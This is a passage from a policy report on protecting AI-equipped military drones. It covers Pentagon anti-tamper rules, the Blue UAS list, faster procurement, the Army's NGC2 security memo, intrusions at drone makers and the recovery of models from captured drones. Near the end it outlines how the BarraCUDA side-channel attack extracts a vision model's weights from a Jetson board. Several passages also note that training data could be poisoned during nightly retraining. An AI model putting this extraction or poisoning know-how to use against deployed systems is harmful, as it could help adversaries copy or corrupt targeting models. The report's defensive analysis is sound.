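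GAO traced the problem to the years before about 2014, when the Pentagon concentrated on defending its office networks. Many weapons had no high-level cybersecurity requirement when development began, so their designers had little reason to spend money on security. The Pentagon has since extended its cybersecurity policies to weapons, and Congress told it to evaluate the vulnerabilities of each weapon system by the end of 2019.

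Progress has been slow. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, found that fewer of the largest programmes than a year earlier had completed key cybersecurity assessments before the relevant milestone. Of 19 programmes on a faster track, meant to produce a prototype or a first batch within five years, four had completed their assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. The share fell from 25% to 21%, but the fall means little because one more programme would have raised it to 26%. The low level in both years matters more, because a flaw is easier to fix before the design is settled.

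Most programmes also had no strategy for "zero trust", an approach in which a network checks every request for access, including those from inside. It helps against theft and tampering because an outside firm can work on one part of the code without seeing or changing the rest. Some programmes replied that their weapons had no network connection. GAO had warned in 2018 that attackers can get into such weapons by other routes, such as their radio and radar receivers.

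### Programme protection

A test finds weaknesses in a weapon that already exists. The Pentagon also has a procedure, called programme protection, for deciding during development what an enemy must not obtain or alter. Its main rules are in Instruction 5000.83, issued in 2020, and each programme records its decisions in a protection plan. If the imagined company's attack drone became a Pentagon programme, the work would go roughly like this:

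1. The programme office and the company identify the critical technology, meaning the parts of the weapon that give American forces an advantage. For the drone, these are probably the vision model and the control program. They also list the components that the drone cannot work without, such as its onboard computer.
2. Intelligence and counterintelligence staff assess who wants the technology, how they could get it, and whether any supplier of a critical component has worrying foreign ties. For an attack drone, they should assume that the enemy will recover some intact.
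3. Engineers and security staff choose measures against each threat and weigh their cost, weight and effect on performance.
4. The programme office writes the measures into the contract, along with a way to check that the company has carried them out.

The measures for the drone might include these:

| Threat | Possible measure | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy copies the model from a captured drone | Encrypted storage, and a chip that erases the key if someone opens it | Theft |
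| An enemy loads altered software | A signature check each time the drone starts | Tampering |
| A supplier delivers a sabotaged chip | Vetting of suppliers and inspection of samples | Tampering |
| A supplier leaks the drawings | Sharing only the drawings that the supplier needs | Theft |
| A foreign customer takes an exported drone apart | An export version without the most sensitive functions | Theft |

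The encrypted storage and the self-erasing chip are examples of anti-tamper. Under the Pentagon's anti-tamper directive, 5200.47E, this means engineering that prevents or delays the exploitation of critical technology in a weapon. The aim is to stop an enemy from copying the technology, finding countermeasures to it or altering the weapon. Anti-tamper works only against someone who has the weapon in hand, so it doesn't protect a copy of the same model on the developer's server.

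A good laboratory with many captured examples and plenty of time may eventually defeat the protection, so the designers try to delay that until the information is no longer useful. This is more realistic for a drone whose model changes every few weeks than for a missile that will serve for thirty years. The Pentagon keeps most of its techniques secret, so outsiders can't judge how well they work.

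Engineers have to choose these measures early, because a protective chip may require a different circuit board. But GAO reported in 2004 that programme managers had trouble deciding which technologies were critical and that some saw anti-tamper as an extra cost. In 2021 it found examples of weapon contracts that left out cybersecurity requirements, the criteria for accepting the work or a way to verify it. A developer could then deliver an unprotected weapon and still be entitled to payment.

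The cost of protection is a bigger obstacle for cheap drones than for expensive missiles. A hypothetical $200 per weapon would barely change the price of a million-dollar missile but would add 10% to that of a $2,000 drone. A buyer might reasonably prefer eleven unprotected drones to ten protected ones, unless the drones' main advantage is the AI model inside them.

### Directive 3000.09

In January 2023, the Pentagon replaced the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires the hardware and software of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. These protections must be appropriate to the harm that could result if a weapon attacked the wrong target or an unauthorised person interfered with it.

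The directive refers to the Pentagon's general cybersecurity instruction, 8500.01, for the details and has no separate standard for model weights or training images. It requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. For the imagined drone, these tests should include disguised trucks. If developers change the software after the tests, they must test it again to check that its safety features still work.

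Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. Before fielding, these officials check, among other things, whether the weapon has adequate anti-tamper and cybersecurity measures. Some defensive systems under human supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

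The directive mainly guards against hijacking and tampering. Its anti-tamper requirement also makes a captured weapon harder to copy, but it does not cover how developers should protect the weapon's files in their offices. It is still more useful than the UN's guiding principle (f), because it binds the officials who buy and field the weapons and specifies who must approve them.

### The Blue List of approved drones

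Small commercial drones seldom go through the full procedure for major weapons. Instead, the Pentagon uses a list of approved models known as Blue UAS ("unmanned aircraft systems") or the Blue List.

The list grew out of a defence law for 2020 that barred the Pentagon from buying drones and certain critical components from China. Congress did not set up an agency to verify compliance, so a maker's claim to meet the law was unverified, as the trade site DroneXL points out. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, started checking drones itself. Its list had five models in 2020 and more than 50 by early 2026. Each has a standing "authority to operate", an official decision to accept the security risk of using it, so a military unit can buy one without a separate approval.

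Autonomy Global's *DIU Blue UAS Recognized Assessors* describes what DIU wanted assessors to examine in 2025:

- who owns and controls the company;
- where the critical electronics come from, which assessors trace by taking the drone apart;
- how well the drone resists attack, which they find out by trying to hack it and checking it against federal standards.

These checks guard mainly against tampering, such as a hidden function in a foreign chip. They can also catch a drone that sends its pictures to a foreign server. The ownership check gives a little protection against theft, since a hostile owner could get the company's designs without hacking it.

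But the assessors examine the drone, not the network on which the company designed it. A manufacturer could get its drone onto the list and still have all its source code stolen through an outdated remote-access gateway. Taking the drone apart also wouldn't reveal that someone had changed the labels on its training images.

### The push to buy drones faster

On 10 July 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo that loosened the Pentagon's rules on small drones. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he wrote in the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025). He said that small drones were more like munitions than expensive aircraft, and that the military should treat them as cheap and replaceable. The memo changed the checks in several ways:

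- Colonels and officers of equivalent rank could authorise their units to buy, test and train with small drones, including laboratory prototypes. The drones had to comply with the laws on foreign parts and stay on closed networks, cut off from the Pentagon's own.
- The first general, admiral or equivalent civilian in the chain of command could approve large purchases of American drones and certify them for the Blue List with a checklist.
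- Several Pentagon offices could each certify drones from permitted foreign countries, as well as unfamiliar American ones with complex supply chains. They had to answer each application within 14 days.
- Drones that soldiers built from listed critical components needed no certification of their own.

The closed networks are a sensible precaution because a sabotaged drone that never connects to the Pentagon's network cannot infect it, though the drone could still fail or attack the wrong target. Letting several offices certify drones may shorten the queue, but a company could apply to the office it expects to be most lenient.

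Hegseth also wanted units to update software within hours, after an automated security check, and to collect data every day so that developers could retrain models every night. In 2018, a programme could need months to test a single fix. Faster updates help defenders because developers can fix a known vulnerability the same day, and a bad update to a small drone usually does less damage than one to a missile. But nightly retraining gives anyone who can alter the data a new chance each night to corrupt the model. An automated scan for faulty code would probably not detect a bus labelled as a military vehicle in the training data. The schedule also leaves little time for the repeat tests that Directive 3000.09 requires for an autonomous weapon.

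The memo told the Pentagon to rate contracting officers and programme executives on speed, flexibility and responsiveness, but not on security. Yet in another memo that month, the Department of Defense (2025) promised not to buy hardware or software whose exposure to hostile foreign influence put missions at risk. This second memo was aimed at tampering and relied on existing programmes such as CMMC and the authority to operate.

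On 3 December 2025, DIU handed the Blue List to the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees the performance of Pentagon contracts (DIU, 2025). By then DIU had processed 81 companies. The agency was to turn the list from a certification programme into a marketplace.

*DCMA accelerates Blue List process* (Kaneshiro, 2026) describes one way for a company to join the list under its new management. The company submits a checklist and hires an approved outside assessor, who reports on whether the drone complies with the defence law. Executive Gov also describes a "select" tier for drones that come in through competitions or partners and keep an existing authority to operate. Kaneshiro mentions no attempt to hack the drone, but DroneXL's account of the list still includes a cybersecurity assessment, so it is unclear whether every new drone gets the attack tests that DIU had planned.

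Outside assessors can handle more drones than a small government office, and DIU had wanted them to be independent of the manufacturers. But each manufacturer chooses and pays its own assessor, which creates the same conflict of interest as in CMMC. Hegseth's memo left the contract agency to check compliance by sampling. If the agency checked ten of the 81 companies each year (the memo gives no number), a company that broke the rules would have about a one in eight chance of being checked in any year.

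These checks now affect many weapons. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners of the second "Gauntlet", a competition in its Drone Dominance Program. An enemy who wants a model's weights needs only one drone that carries them, and the Blue List's published checks are not designed to measure how hard the weights would be to extract.

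### The Army's memo on its battlefield network

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is an example of a military trying to buy complex software quickly. NGC2 connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. It is not a weapon, but some of its applications help soldiers operate drones. In 2025 the Army gave Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, a $100 million contract for a prototype. Anduril's partners included Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Microsoft. Anduril had a version working in a battlefield test within eight weeks of the award.

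On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype of Anduril and Palantir's battlefield communication system, wrote an internal memo about its security. Breaking Defense first reported the memo. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Chiulli added that the Army could not verify that the software itself was secure.

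Any authorised user of NGC2 could open all its applications and data, whatever their security clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. NIST's requirements oblige the defence department's contractors, including firms of forty people, to limit access and keep such logs. NGC2 also ran other companies' applications that had not been through an Army security assessment. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. These larger numbers may overstate the danger, because some of the reported flaws could have turned out to be harmless.

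Chiulli judged that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain lasting, undetectable access to it. The weaknesses could have allowed an insider to copy classified data without leaving a trace, or a malicious application to change what commanders saw. The memo did not report that either had happened.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said that it had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. That may be true, but it does not answer the criticism of the whole system, including the other companies' applications. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that the review had helped the Army sort the flaws by urgency and reduce the risks.

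Garciga's account is plausible, since prototypes are tested to find faults, and the Army found these before it issued the system widely. But missing logs and unlimited access are basic faults. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) quotes Chiulli's criticism of an apparent "rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", which suggests that the schedule was part of the cause.

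In December 2025 Congress considered withholding half of NGC2's development money until it had better proof that the system worked, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Army continued the programme, and by August 2026 NGC2 had more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials described a much stricter process in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Each application went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it, and the scans continued afterwards. The Army said it had excluded vendors that could not meet its requirements. In a recent test, monitoring software detected odd behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators looked for signs of a break-in.

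These measures guard mainly against tampering, although stricter access and monitoring would also make theft harder. They address many of Chiulli's criticisms, but the evidence that they work comes from the officials who run the programme or defend its networks. An application that behaves normally while copying data might not set off the same alarm.

An earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to replace this with a single login and keep the other checks in the background. People who have to use a device in combat will look for ways around such passwords, even though the old system may have looked safer.

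The Army declared NGC2 ready to expand in August. The Army secretary said in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* that the greatest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". By late September, the III Armored Corps, based at Fort Hood in Texas, was receiving the system, according to Lawrence (2026) in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*. In October, the Army awarded nine companies contracts worth $93.6 million to build more applications, according to Ceder (2026) in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. The Army will have to scan all the new code, but the companies will write and store it on their own networks.

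## 2022–2026: Hacking and leaks at drone makers

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both armies came to depend on drones, and drone designers' networks became more attractive targets. Since then, hackers or insiders have exposed data from two Russian drone makers, a German one and several suppliers in Europe and Taiwan. It is mostly unclear how much design data they took, because the victims have revealed little and some of the attackers had reasons to exaggerate.

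### The Alabuga documents

The best-confirmed leak came from an insider. In August 2023, Dalton Bennett and Mary Ilyushina reported in the Washington Post on internal documents from a factory in Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, Russia. Russia was preparing to build Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone there under the Russian name Geran-2. The source had worked on the project, opposed the war and hoped publicity would hinder the factory's work. The documents included technical schematics, staff records, memos to the Iranian partners and presentations for Russia's defence ministry.

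The papers revealed Russia's plan to have 6,000 drones by the summer of 2025. Workers would first reassemble drones that Iran delivered in pieces, then make the airframes themselves and fit them with Iranian engines and electronics, and finally build more than 4,000 with little Iranian help. Most of the 130 electronic components on the parts list came from Western companies, especially American ones, and only four were Russian. The factory was also having trouble filling specialist jobs.

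The engineers also hoped to improve the drone, for example by making several drones coordinate an attack by themselves. The version they were then building flew to coordinates that its operators entered before launch, so it was not an autonomous weapon. The Post did not mention any targeting software among the documents.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that studies weapons programmes, examined the documents for the Post and judged them authentic. Satellite images showed construction at the site the documents identified.

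In a second leak, in February 2024, a hacker group called Prana Network published files that it said came from the email of Sahara Thunder, an Iranian front company. According to press accounts of the files, Iran had offered Russia 6,000 drones at $193,000 each, or 2,000 at $290,000 each. At the lower price, the drones alone would cost about $1.16 billion, which fits the billion-dollar deal in the Post's report, though a forger could have started from that report. Two months later, the US Treasury sanctioned Sahara Thunder for its part in the drone trade with Russia, which supports the company's role but not the exact prices.

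The leaks were more useful to sanctions officials than to anyone who wanted to copy the drone, because a parts list with manufacturers' names gives investigators specific products to trace. But the publicity does not seem to have slowed the Alabuga factory much. According to Ukrainian intelligence figures that CNN reported in late 2024, it made about 2,700 drones in 2023 and 5,800 in the first nine months of 2024. If those figures are right, the factory passed its target of 6,000 roughly a year early.

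Alabuga is also a rare case in which outsiders can see how long the recipient of a shared design expected to need to produce it largely on its own. Russia had the drawings, as well as Iranian parts and instructors that a thief would not have had, and still planned to spend more than two years becoming mostly independent.

### Intrusions in Taiwan and Europe

Security companies discovered the next cases, and they learned more about the break-ins than about what was stolen. In September 2024 the security firm Trend Micro described attacks on drone makers in Taiwan by a group it named TIDRONE, which it thought was probably Chinese-speaking. Several victims used the same business-management software, so the attackers may have got in through a supplier. Trend Micro suspected espionage but did not publish a list of stolen designs.

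In *North Korean Lazarus group targets the drone sector in Europe* (2025), the Slovak security company ESET describes intrusions at three defence companies in Central and Southeastern Europe. ESET attributes them with high confidence to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea and active since at least 2009.

Lazarus has long used fake job offers, in a campaign that ESET calls Operation DreamJob. The target typically receives a description of a well-paid job, along with a doctored program for reading it. At the three companies, the attackers installed a remote-control tool that gave them full command of the infected computers. ESET concluded that deceived employees had "almost certainly" let them in. Fake job offers suit this purpose because an employee who is thinking of leaving has good reason not to mention the offer at work.

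ESET did not name the companies. A summary by the news aggregator Particle.news describes them as a metal engineering firm, a maker of aircraft components and a defence contractor, and dates the intrusions to late March 2025. Two of the three reportedly work on drone parts or software. According to ESET, one of them helps produce at least two drone models that Ukraine uses and supplies parts for advanced single-rotor drones, which are in effect small uncrewed helicopters. North Korea is developing aircraft of that type.

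The claim that Lazarus wanted drone designs is an inference, and ESET presents it as one. It has several supports:

- North Korea was investing heavily in drone production, and had relied on theft and on taking foreign products apart to develop its earlier drones.
- North Korean soldiers were in Russia at the time, reportedly fighting in the Kursk region, where they may have met the victims' drones in use.
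- The companies made types of equipment that North Korea also makes, and might want to improve.
- One of the attackers' programs contained the word "drone".

Peter Kálnai, the ESET researcher who discovered the attacks, thought the word "drone" in the program's name significantly strengthened the case. DroneXL's *North Korean Hackers Target European Drone Makers* (2025) goes further, calling the name a smoking gun and reporting that every program of that kind carried it, whereas ESET's release mentions only one. The word is ambiguous, however, because hackers also use "drone" for an infected computer that someone else controls.

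The choice of victims is weaker evidence of an interest in drones than it looks, because Lazarus has attacked aerospace and defence firms for years and many of them now make something for drones. If we guess that a third of them do, three picked at random would include at least two with drone work about 26% of the time. ESET was suitably cautious in concluding that the operation was likely, "at least partially", an attempt to steal drone know-how.

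Attacks by other North Korean hackers make that conclusion more believable. CISA's *DPRK Cyber Group Conducts Global Espionage Campaign* (2024), a joint warning by American, British and South Korean agencies, describes a group called Andariel that mainly attacks defence, aerospace, nuclear and engineering organisations. The group aims to collect technical information for North Korea's military and nuclear programmes. This is evidence of a general interest in weapon designs, but Andariel is a different group from Lazarus, so its attacks don't show what Lazarus wanted from these three companies.

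ESET described the attackers' "suspected" goal but did not report that any data had left the companies. Still, someone with full control of an engineer's computer can copy whatever that engineer can open, possibly including model weights. The victims may know more than they have made public, or may not have kept the logs needed to find out whether data was taken.

ESET traced the attackers' main tool to October 2022, when it arrived with a fake job offer that used the name of Airbus. ESET later found it at an Indian technology firm, a Polish defence company, a British maker of industrial automation and an Italian aerospace company. ESET sells products that detect such tools, so it has an interest in drawing attention to them, but a group that can use much the same method for nearly three years is evidently still finding employers without adequate protection.

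The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, in *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026), mentions a group called GhostShell that had been posing as a maker of interceptor drones since February 2026. The group mainly targeted Ukrainian defence and procurement organisations, which routinely have to deal with unfamiliar drone companies.

### Gaskar Group

Ukraine has also stolen from drone makers. In July 2025 its military intelligence agency, HUR, and two volunteer hacker groups, the Ukrainian Cyber Alliance and BO Team, announced that they had broken into Gaskar Group. BeyondMachines' *Ukrainian cyber attack targets Russian drone manufacturer Gaskar Group* (2025) describes Gaskar as one of Russia's largest suppliers of military drones.

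The attackers claimed 47 terabytes of technical information and 10 terabytes of backups. The material reportedly included complete design documents, drone source code, employees' home addresses and evidence that Gaskar worked with Chinese manufacturers. The attackers also said they had disabled 250 systems, including 46 virtual servers and more than 200 workstations. HUR claimed this had paralysed Gaskar's accounting and production software, and Ukrainian officials thought production might have stopped.

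Gaskar told a Russian news channel that there had been "an attempted attack" and that its facilities were working normally, but it did not answer journalists' questions in detail. Both sides had a motive for their accounts, since Ukraine gains if Russian soldiers and customers think the company is crippled, and Gaskar gains if they think nothing happened.

Outsiders could confirm very little except that someone had attacked the company. No independent researcher appears to have verified the amount of data or published an analysis of the source code. A drawing that matched a captured Gaskar drone, but also showed parts nobody outside the company had seen, would be much better evidence than a figure for the amount of data. HUR may have such drawings and prefer to keep them secret so it can use them against the drones.

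The hackers may not have copied all 47 terabytes. BeyondMachines lists the data as "compromised", which could mean copied, deleted or both. Copying that much would take about 44 days over an office line of 100 megabits per second, and more than four days over a line ten times as fast. Deleting it would be far quicker, so the hackers could have copied the files that interested them and wiped the rest.

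The amount of data is not a good measure of its value. Forty-seven terabytes is about 77 times what Chinese hackers took from a US Navy contractor in 2018, but video of test flights can fill terabytes. The source code would be a small part of the total and, if HUR has it, probably the most useful part, because it could show how the drones respond to jamming. Gaskar could change the software once it knew about the theft, but drones already at the front would need the update too.

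The hackers behind the Chinese thefts from American contractors kept them secret for as long as they could. The hackers who sabotaged Gaskar's servers gave up any chance of staying in the network and copying each new version of the software, because the company would have noticed the dead servers at once.

### Quantum Systems

In autumn 2026, hackers broke into Quantum Systems, a drone maker based near Munich, and used its software updates to attack its customers. The company supplies reconnaissance drones to the German, Spanish and Dutch armed forces and to Ukraine. It has over 2,000 employees and reached a valuation of €7 billion that year, so it could afford far more security than a forty-person company.

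Quantum Systems has confirmed only the outline of what happened. On 12 November it announced that it had detected an attack in late October and that an internal investigation had found an active intrusion by "hostile actors". *Виробник дронів Quantum Systems зазнав кібератаки на сервер оновлень ПЗ QBase* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, reports that the company said its staff and the German authorities had contained the threat and that its drones posed no risk to their operators. The company linked the attack to its support for Ukraine but named no group or country.

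*Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (2026), from the Russian security news site SecurityLab, summarises reports by the Financial Times and Der Spiegel that detail the tampering. The attackers reached the server that distributes updates for QBase, the ground software operators use to plan missions, control flights and process drone recordings. They put an infected file there, disguised as an official update. The file reached servers of the German armed forces and other customers, where a check exposed it, according to Коммерсантъ's *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026).

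The German military stopped flying all of the company's drones, which kept them out of an exercise. It had lifted the restriction by 13 November. No other customer had paused its flights.

Nobody has confirmed that the malware reached a drone. It is also unclear how many customers installed the file or whether the attackers gained access to any customer's network. Malware on a ground station could be valuable to an enemy even if it never reached the aircraft, because the station's computer holds flight plans and reconnaissance pictures and may reveal where the operators are.

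By tampering with a supplier's updates, a hacker can reach many organisations through one break-in. The NotPetya attack of 2017 also began this way, with a false update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Digital signatures should prevent such attacks. Public accounts of the Quantum Systems case leave out whether the false update had a valid signature. If it did, the attackers had probably obtained the signing key or got into the system that uses it, and the company would have to replace the key. If it did not, the customers' copies of QBase should have refused to install it.

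The claim that designs were stolen comes from the hackers' side. A Russian hacker who goes by PalachPro said the attackers had taken drawings and financial information, in an interview with the newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, *Хакеры «обнулили» дроны ВСУ* (2026). The partisan Russian site Pronedra quotes more of the interview in *Дроны НАТО превратили в «кирпичи»* (2026). PalachPro credited the attack to "our comrades", and said they wanted to punish the company for helping Ukraine and had hacked the company but hardly the drones.

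PalachPro was therefore describing other people's work, and neither article includes a stolen file as proof. Pronedra also wrote that the attack had turned the drones into useless plastic and metal. That contradicts both PalachPro's remark and the German military's return to flying within days.

It is not known whether Quantum Systems lost design data. Press accounts of the company's statement mention neither a theft of drawings nor a denial of one. PalachPro's claim is plausible, because intruders who could plant a file on the update server had probably looked around the network first, as the intruders at QinetiQ did. But the hacker sympathised with the attackers and had reason to exaggerate, while the company had reason to play down the breach.

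The company had technology worth stealing. Quantum Systems (2025) says its small reconnaissance drone, Twister, classifies targets on board with a Jetson Orin computer. Twister passes the results to a human operator, but a thief could put the same kind of classification model into an attack drone. Quantum Systems also makes attack and interceptor drones through joint ventures in Ukraine.

The attackers' identity is also still unknown. Prosecutors in Bamberg are investigating persons unknown, and German military counterintelligence, the domestic intelligence service and the federal cybersecurity office are all involved, according to dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026). Russia is the obvious suspect. Germany's domestic intelligence service had already warned of Russian attacks on defence companies that support Ukraine, according to B.T.'s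 *Tysk droneproducent udsat for cyberangreb fra fjendtlig aktør* (2026). PalachPro's boast about "comrades" in a Russian newspaper fits that suspicion but is poor evidence of who was responsible.

### The cases compared

No one has confirmed the theft of a drone's model weights in any of these cases. The closest case is HUR's claim to have taken source code from Gaskar, but HUR has not specified whether that code is used to select targets.

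This is only slightly reassuring, because a company may not notice the loss of such a small file. Neither the company nor a state that stole it would have much reason to announce the theft. Cases become public mostly when the attackers want attention, when they break something, or when a security company happens to find their tools. The table therefore probably leaves out the most successful thefts.

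| Case | Attacker | Route | Data taken | Degree of confirmation | Targeting software or model weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabuga, Russia, 2023 | An insider opposed to the war | Disclosure to a newspaper | Schematics, parts list, production plans, staff records | Strong: outside experts and satellite pictures supported the documents | None reported |
| Sahara Thunder, Iran, 2024 | Prana Network | Intrusion into e-mail | Prices and contract papers | Partial: the figures fit the Alabuga documents | None reported |
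| Drone makers in Taiwan, 2024 | TIDRONE, probably Chinese-speaking | Possibly a software supplier | Unknown | Trend Micro found the intrusions but confirmed no loss of designs | Unknown |
| Three European defence firms, 2025 | Lazarus, linked to North Korea | Almost certainly fake job offers | Unknown | ESET found the intrusions but confirmed no loss; the motive is an inference | Unknown |
| Gaskar, Russia, 2025 | HUR and two volunteer groups | Network intrusion | The attackers claim 47 terabytes, including design documents | Weak: the company admits only an attempted attack | Source code claimed, but its function is unknown |
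| Quantum Systems, Germany, 2026 | Unidentified | Company network, then the update server | PalachPro claims drawings and financial data | Strong for the break-in, good for the false update, weak for the theft | None reported |

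## 2022–2026: Captured drones and the extraction of their models

An enemy may only have to pick up a drone that failed to explode to get its model, whereas the attackers in the earlier cases had to break into a network or find an insider. Ukrainian investigators have found AI computers inside several kinds of Russian drone, and in 2026 they said they could read the software in one of them. In the laboratory, researchers have also recovered a few of a model's weights by measuring the electromagnetic emissions of the chip that runs it, without reading the model's file.

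### AI computers in Russian weapons

Most published examinations of captured drones list parts. The Institute for Science and International Security, which judged the Alabuga documents authentic, also studied pictures of recovered Lancet-3 attack drones and identified many Western components.

In June 2025 the Ukrainian intelligence agency HUR published its findings on the V2U, an attack drone that Russia was using near Sumy in north-eastern Ukraine. According to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025), the drone's computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module for running AI. UNITED24 Media reported that most of the other parts, including the motor and the solid-state drive, were also Chinese, and that HUR had named one Russian and two Chinese suppliers. Operators could take manual control through a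 Ukrainian mobile network.

HUR said the V2U could search for and choose targets by itself. Calibre Defence reasoned that the camera and computer could compare the ground with pictures loaded before the flight, and could find targets if the developers had trained the models well. The parts are consistent with HUR's claim but do not prove it, because a drone that only recognised terrain would need much the same parts.

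Later that month HUR examined a new version of the Shahed-136 that Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, lists an infrared camera and another Jetson Orin. Tom's Hardware reported that Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, claimed the drone identified targets on its own. Klochkov had a reason to stress the threat, since the same post complained about slow Ukrainian procurement. HUR was more careful when it found a Jetson Orin in Russia's S-71 Monochrome cruise missile. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026) treats the module only as a possible sign of AI.

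Recovered parts are better evidence of supply. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), HUR's records date the missile's module to March 2025, three years after Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia. In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, Jackson (2026) counted nine Nvidia entries, across seven types of weapon, among the 6,377 component records in HUR's public database that November. None of these accounts mentions a recovered model.

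### The Molniya's unencrypted computer

On 6 July 2026 Russian Molniya drones, a cheap fixed-wing type, attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian investigators think no human chose the final target. They think so because the drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen in the group sent radio signals. An operator apparently programmes the drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, where it looks for propane tanks or other objects it has learned to recognise. If so, the Molniya is an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. CSIS had found no such weapons in Ukraine in early 2025.

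The missing antenna is weak evidence by itself because, as DroneXL notes, a drone can fly to fixed coordinates on a decades-old autopilot. DroneXL adds that such a drone would not need a Jetson, but a drone could use one to recognise terrain, as the V2U might. The software is better evidence. The computer was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could view its terrain pictures, and they said its code showed what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

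Reporters could check only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed them the wreckage of two AI-equipped Molniyas, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. The article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians, and the description of the code comes from the Ukrainian side.

Neither Meduza nor DroneXL reports that anyone copied the model's weights. But the drone needs its weights on board to recognise anything, and experts who can read the pictures and code on its computer can probably copy the model file too. The list of target names in the code shows only what the developers wanted the drone to find, while the weights would let Ukraine test which disguises stop the drone from recognising a propane tank. If Ukraine has the weights, it has good reason not to say so, since Russia could respond by retraining the model.

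A copied model might also help counter other drones. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote three days before the attack that Russia was using the V2U to train its neural network. If the Molniya's model came from that work, the two drones may share weaknesses. Ukraine runs the same risk, because its forces have been testing drones in occupied Crimea that choose their own targets.

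### Architecture, weights and imitation

Encryption would have made the Molniya's files unreadable, so an examiner would have had to learn about the model by observing its behavior. This method can produce three different results.

Extracting a model can give an examiner three different things. The first is the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the model's layers and how they connect, without the values learned in training. The second is the weights, which are those learned values and make a working copy when combined with the architecture. The third is an imitation, a new model that the examiner trains on the original's outputs. It has different weights and will sometimes be wrong where the original is right.

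The architecture is the least secret of these for a developer who starts from open-source vision code, as the imagined drone company does. A thief still needs it to extract the weights, and it also helps in imitating the model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model theft, describes researchers who worked out a network's architecture from its emissions and then trained a substitute.

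To imitate a captured drone's model, an examiner would have to get the computer running, show it thousands of pictures and record its outputs. Steering commands alone reveal far less about the model than a list of detected objects with confidence scores. But even a rough imitation may be good enough for designing disguises, since the *CDUPatch* patterns often fooled a detector other than the one they were tuned on.

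### BarraCUDA

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to extract weights from the kind of computer found in Russian drones. It targeted two Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano.

The attack works out a vision model's weights from the faint electromagnetic signals a chip gives off while running it. The model multiplies parts of a picture by its weights and adds up the results in steps, and the signal at each step depends on how the running total changes. Someone who knows the pictures can guess a weight, calculate the totals it would produce and predict how the signal should vary from one picture to the next. The correct guess matches the measurements better than the wrong ones.

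The steps are what make the attack feasible. A small filter in such a model might have nine weights, and the researchers considered 35,330 possible values for each 16-bit weight:

guesses if the attacker can test one weight at a time = 9 × 35,330 ≈ 318,000

guesses if the attacker has to test all nine together = 35,330⁹ ≈ 10⁴¹

The researchers used an electromagnetic probe, a fast oscilloscope and a graphics card for the calculations. They also used a second board of the same type to learn where the signals appeared. They needed to open the target, know the model's architecture and have the model process a large number of known inputs. For weights stored in 8 bits, they sometimes also had to choose the inputs.

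The researchers targeted a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network. On the Jetson Nano, they extracted 9,564 parameters from the first two layers after ten days of measurements and a day or two of processing. On the Orin Nano, the measurements took only a day, but they recovered just 316 parameters, all from the first layer. The standard EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so they recovered the equivalent of roughly 0.2% and 0.006% of a full model. The weights in the Jetson Nano experiment were random numbers, not trained values.

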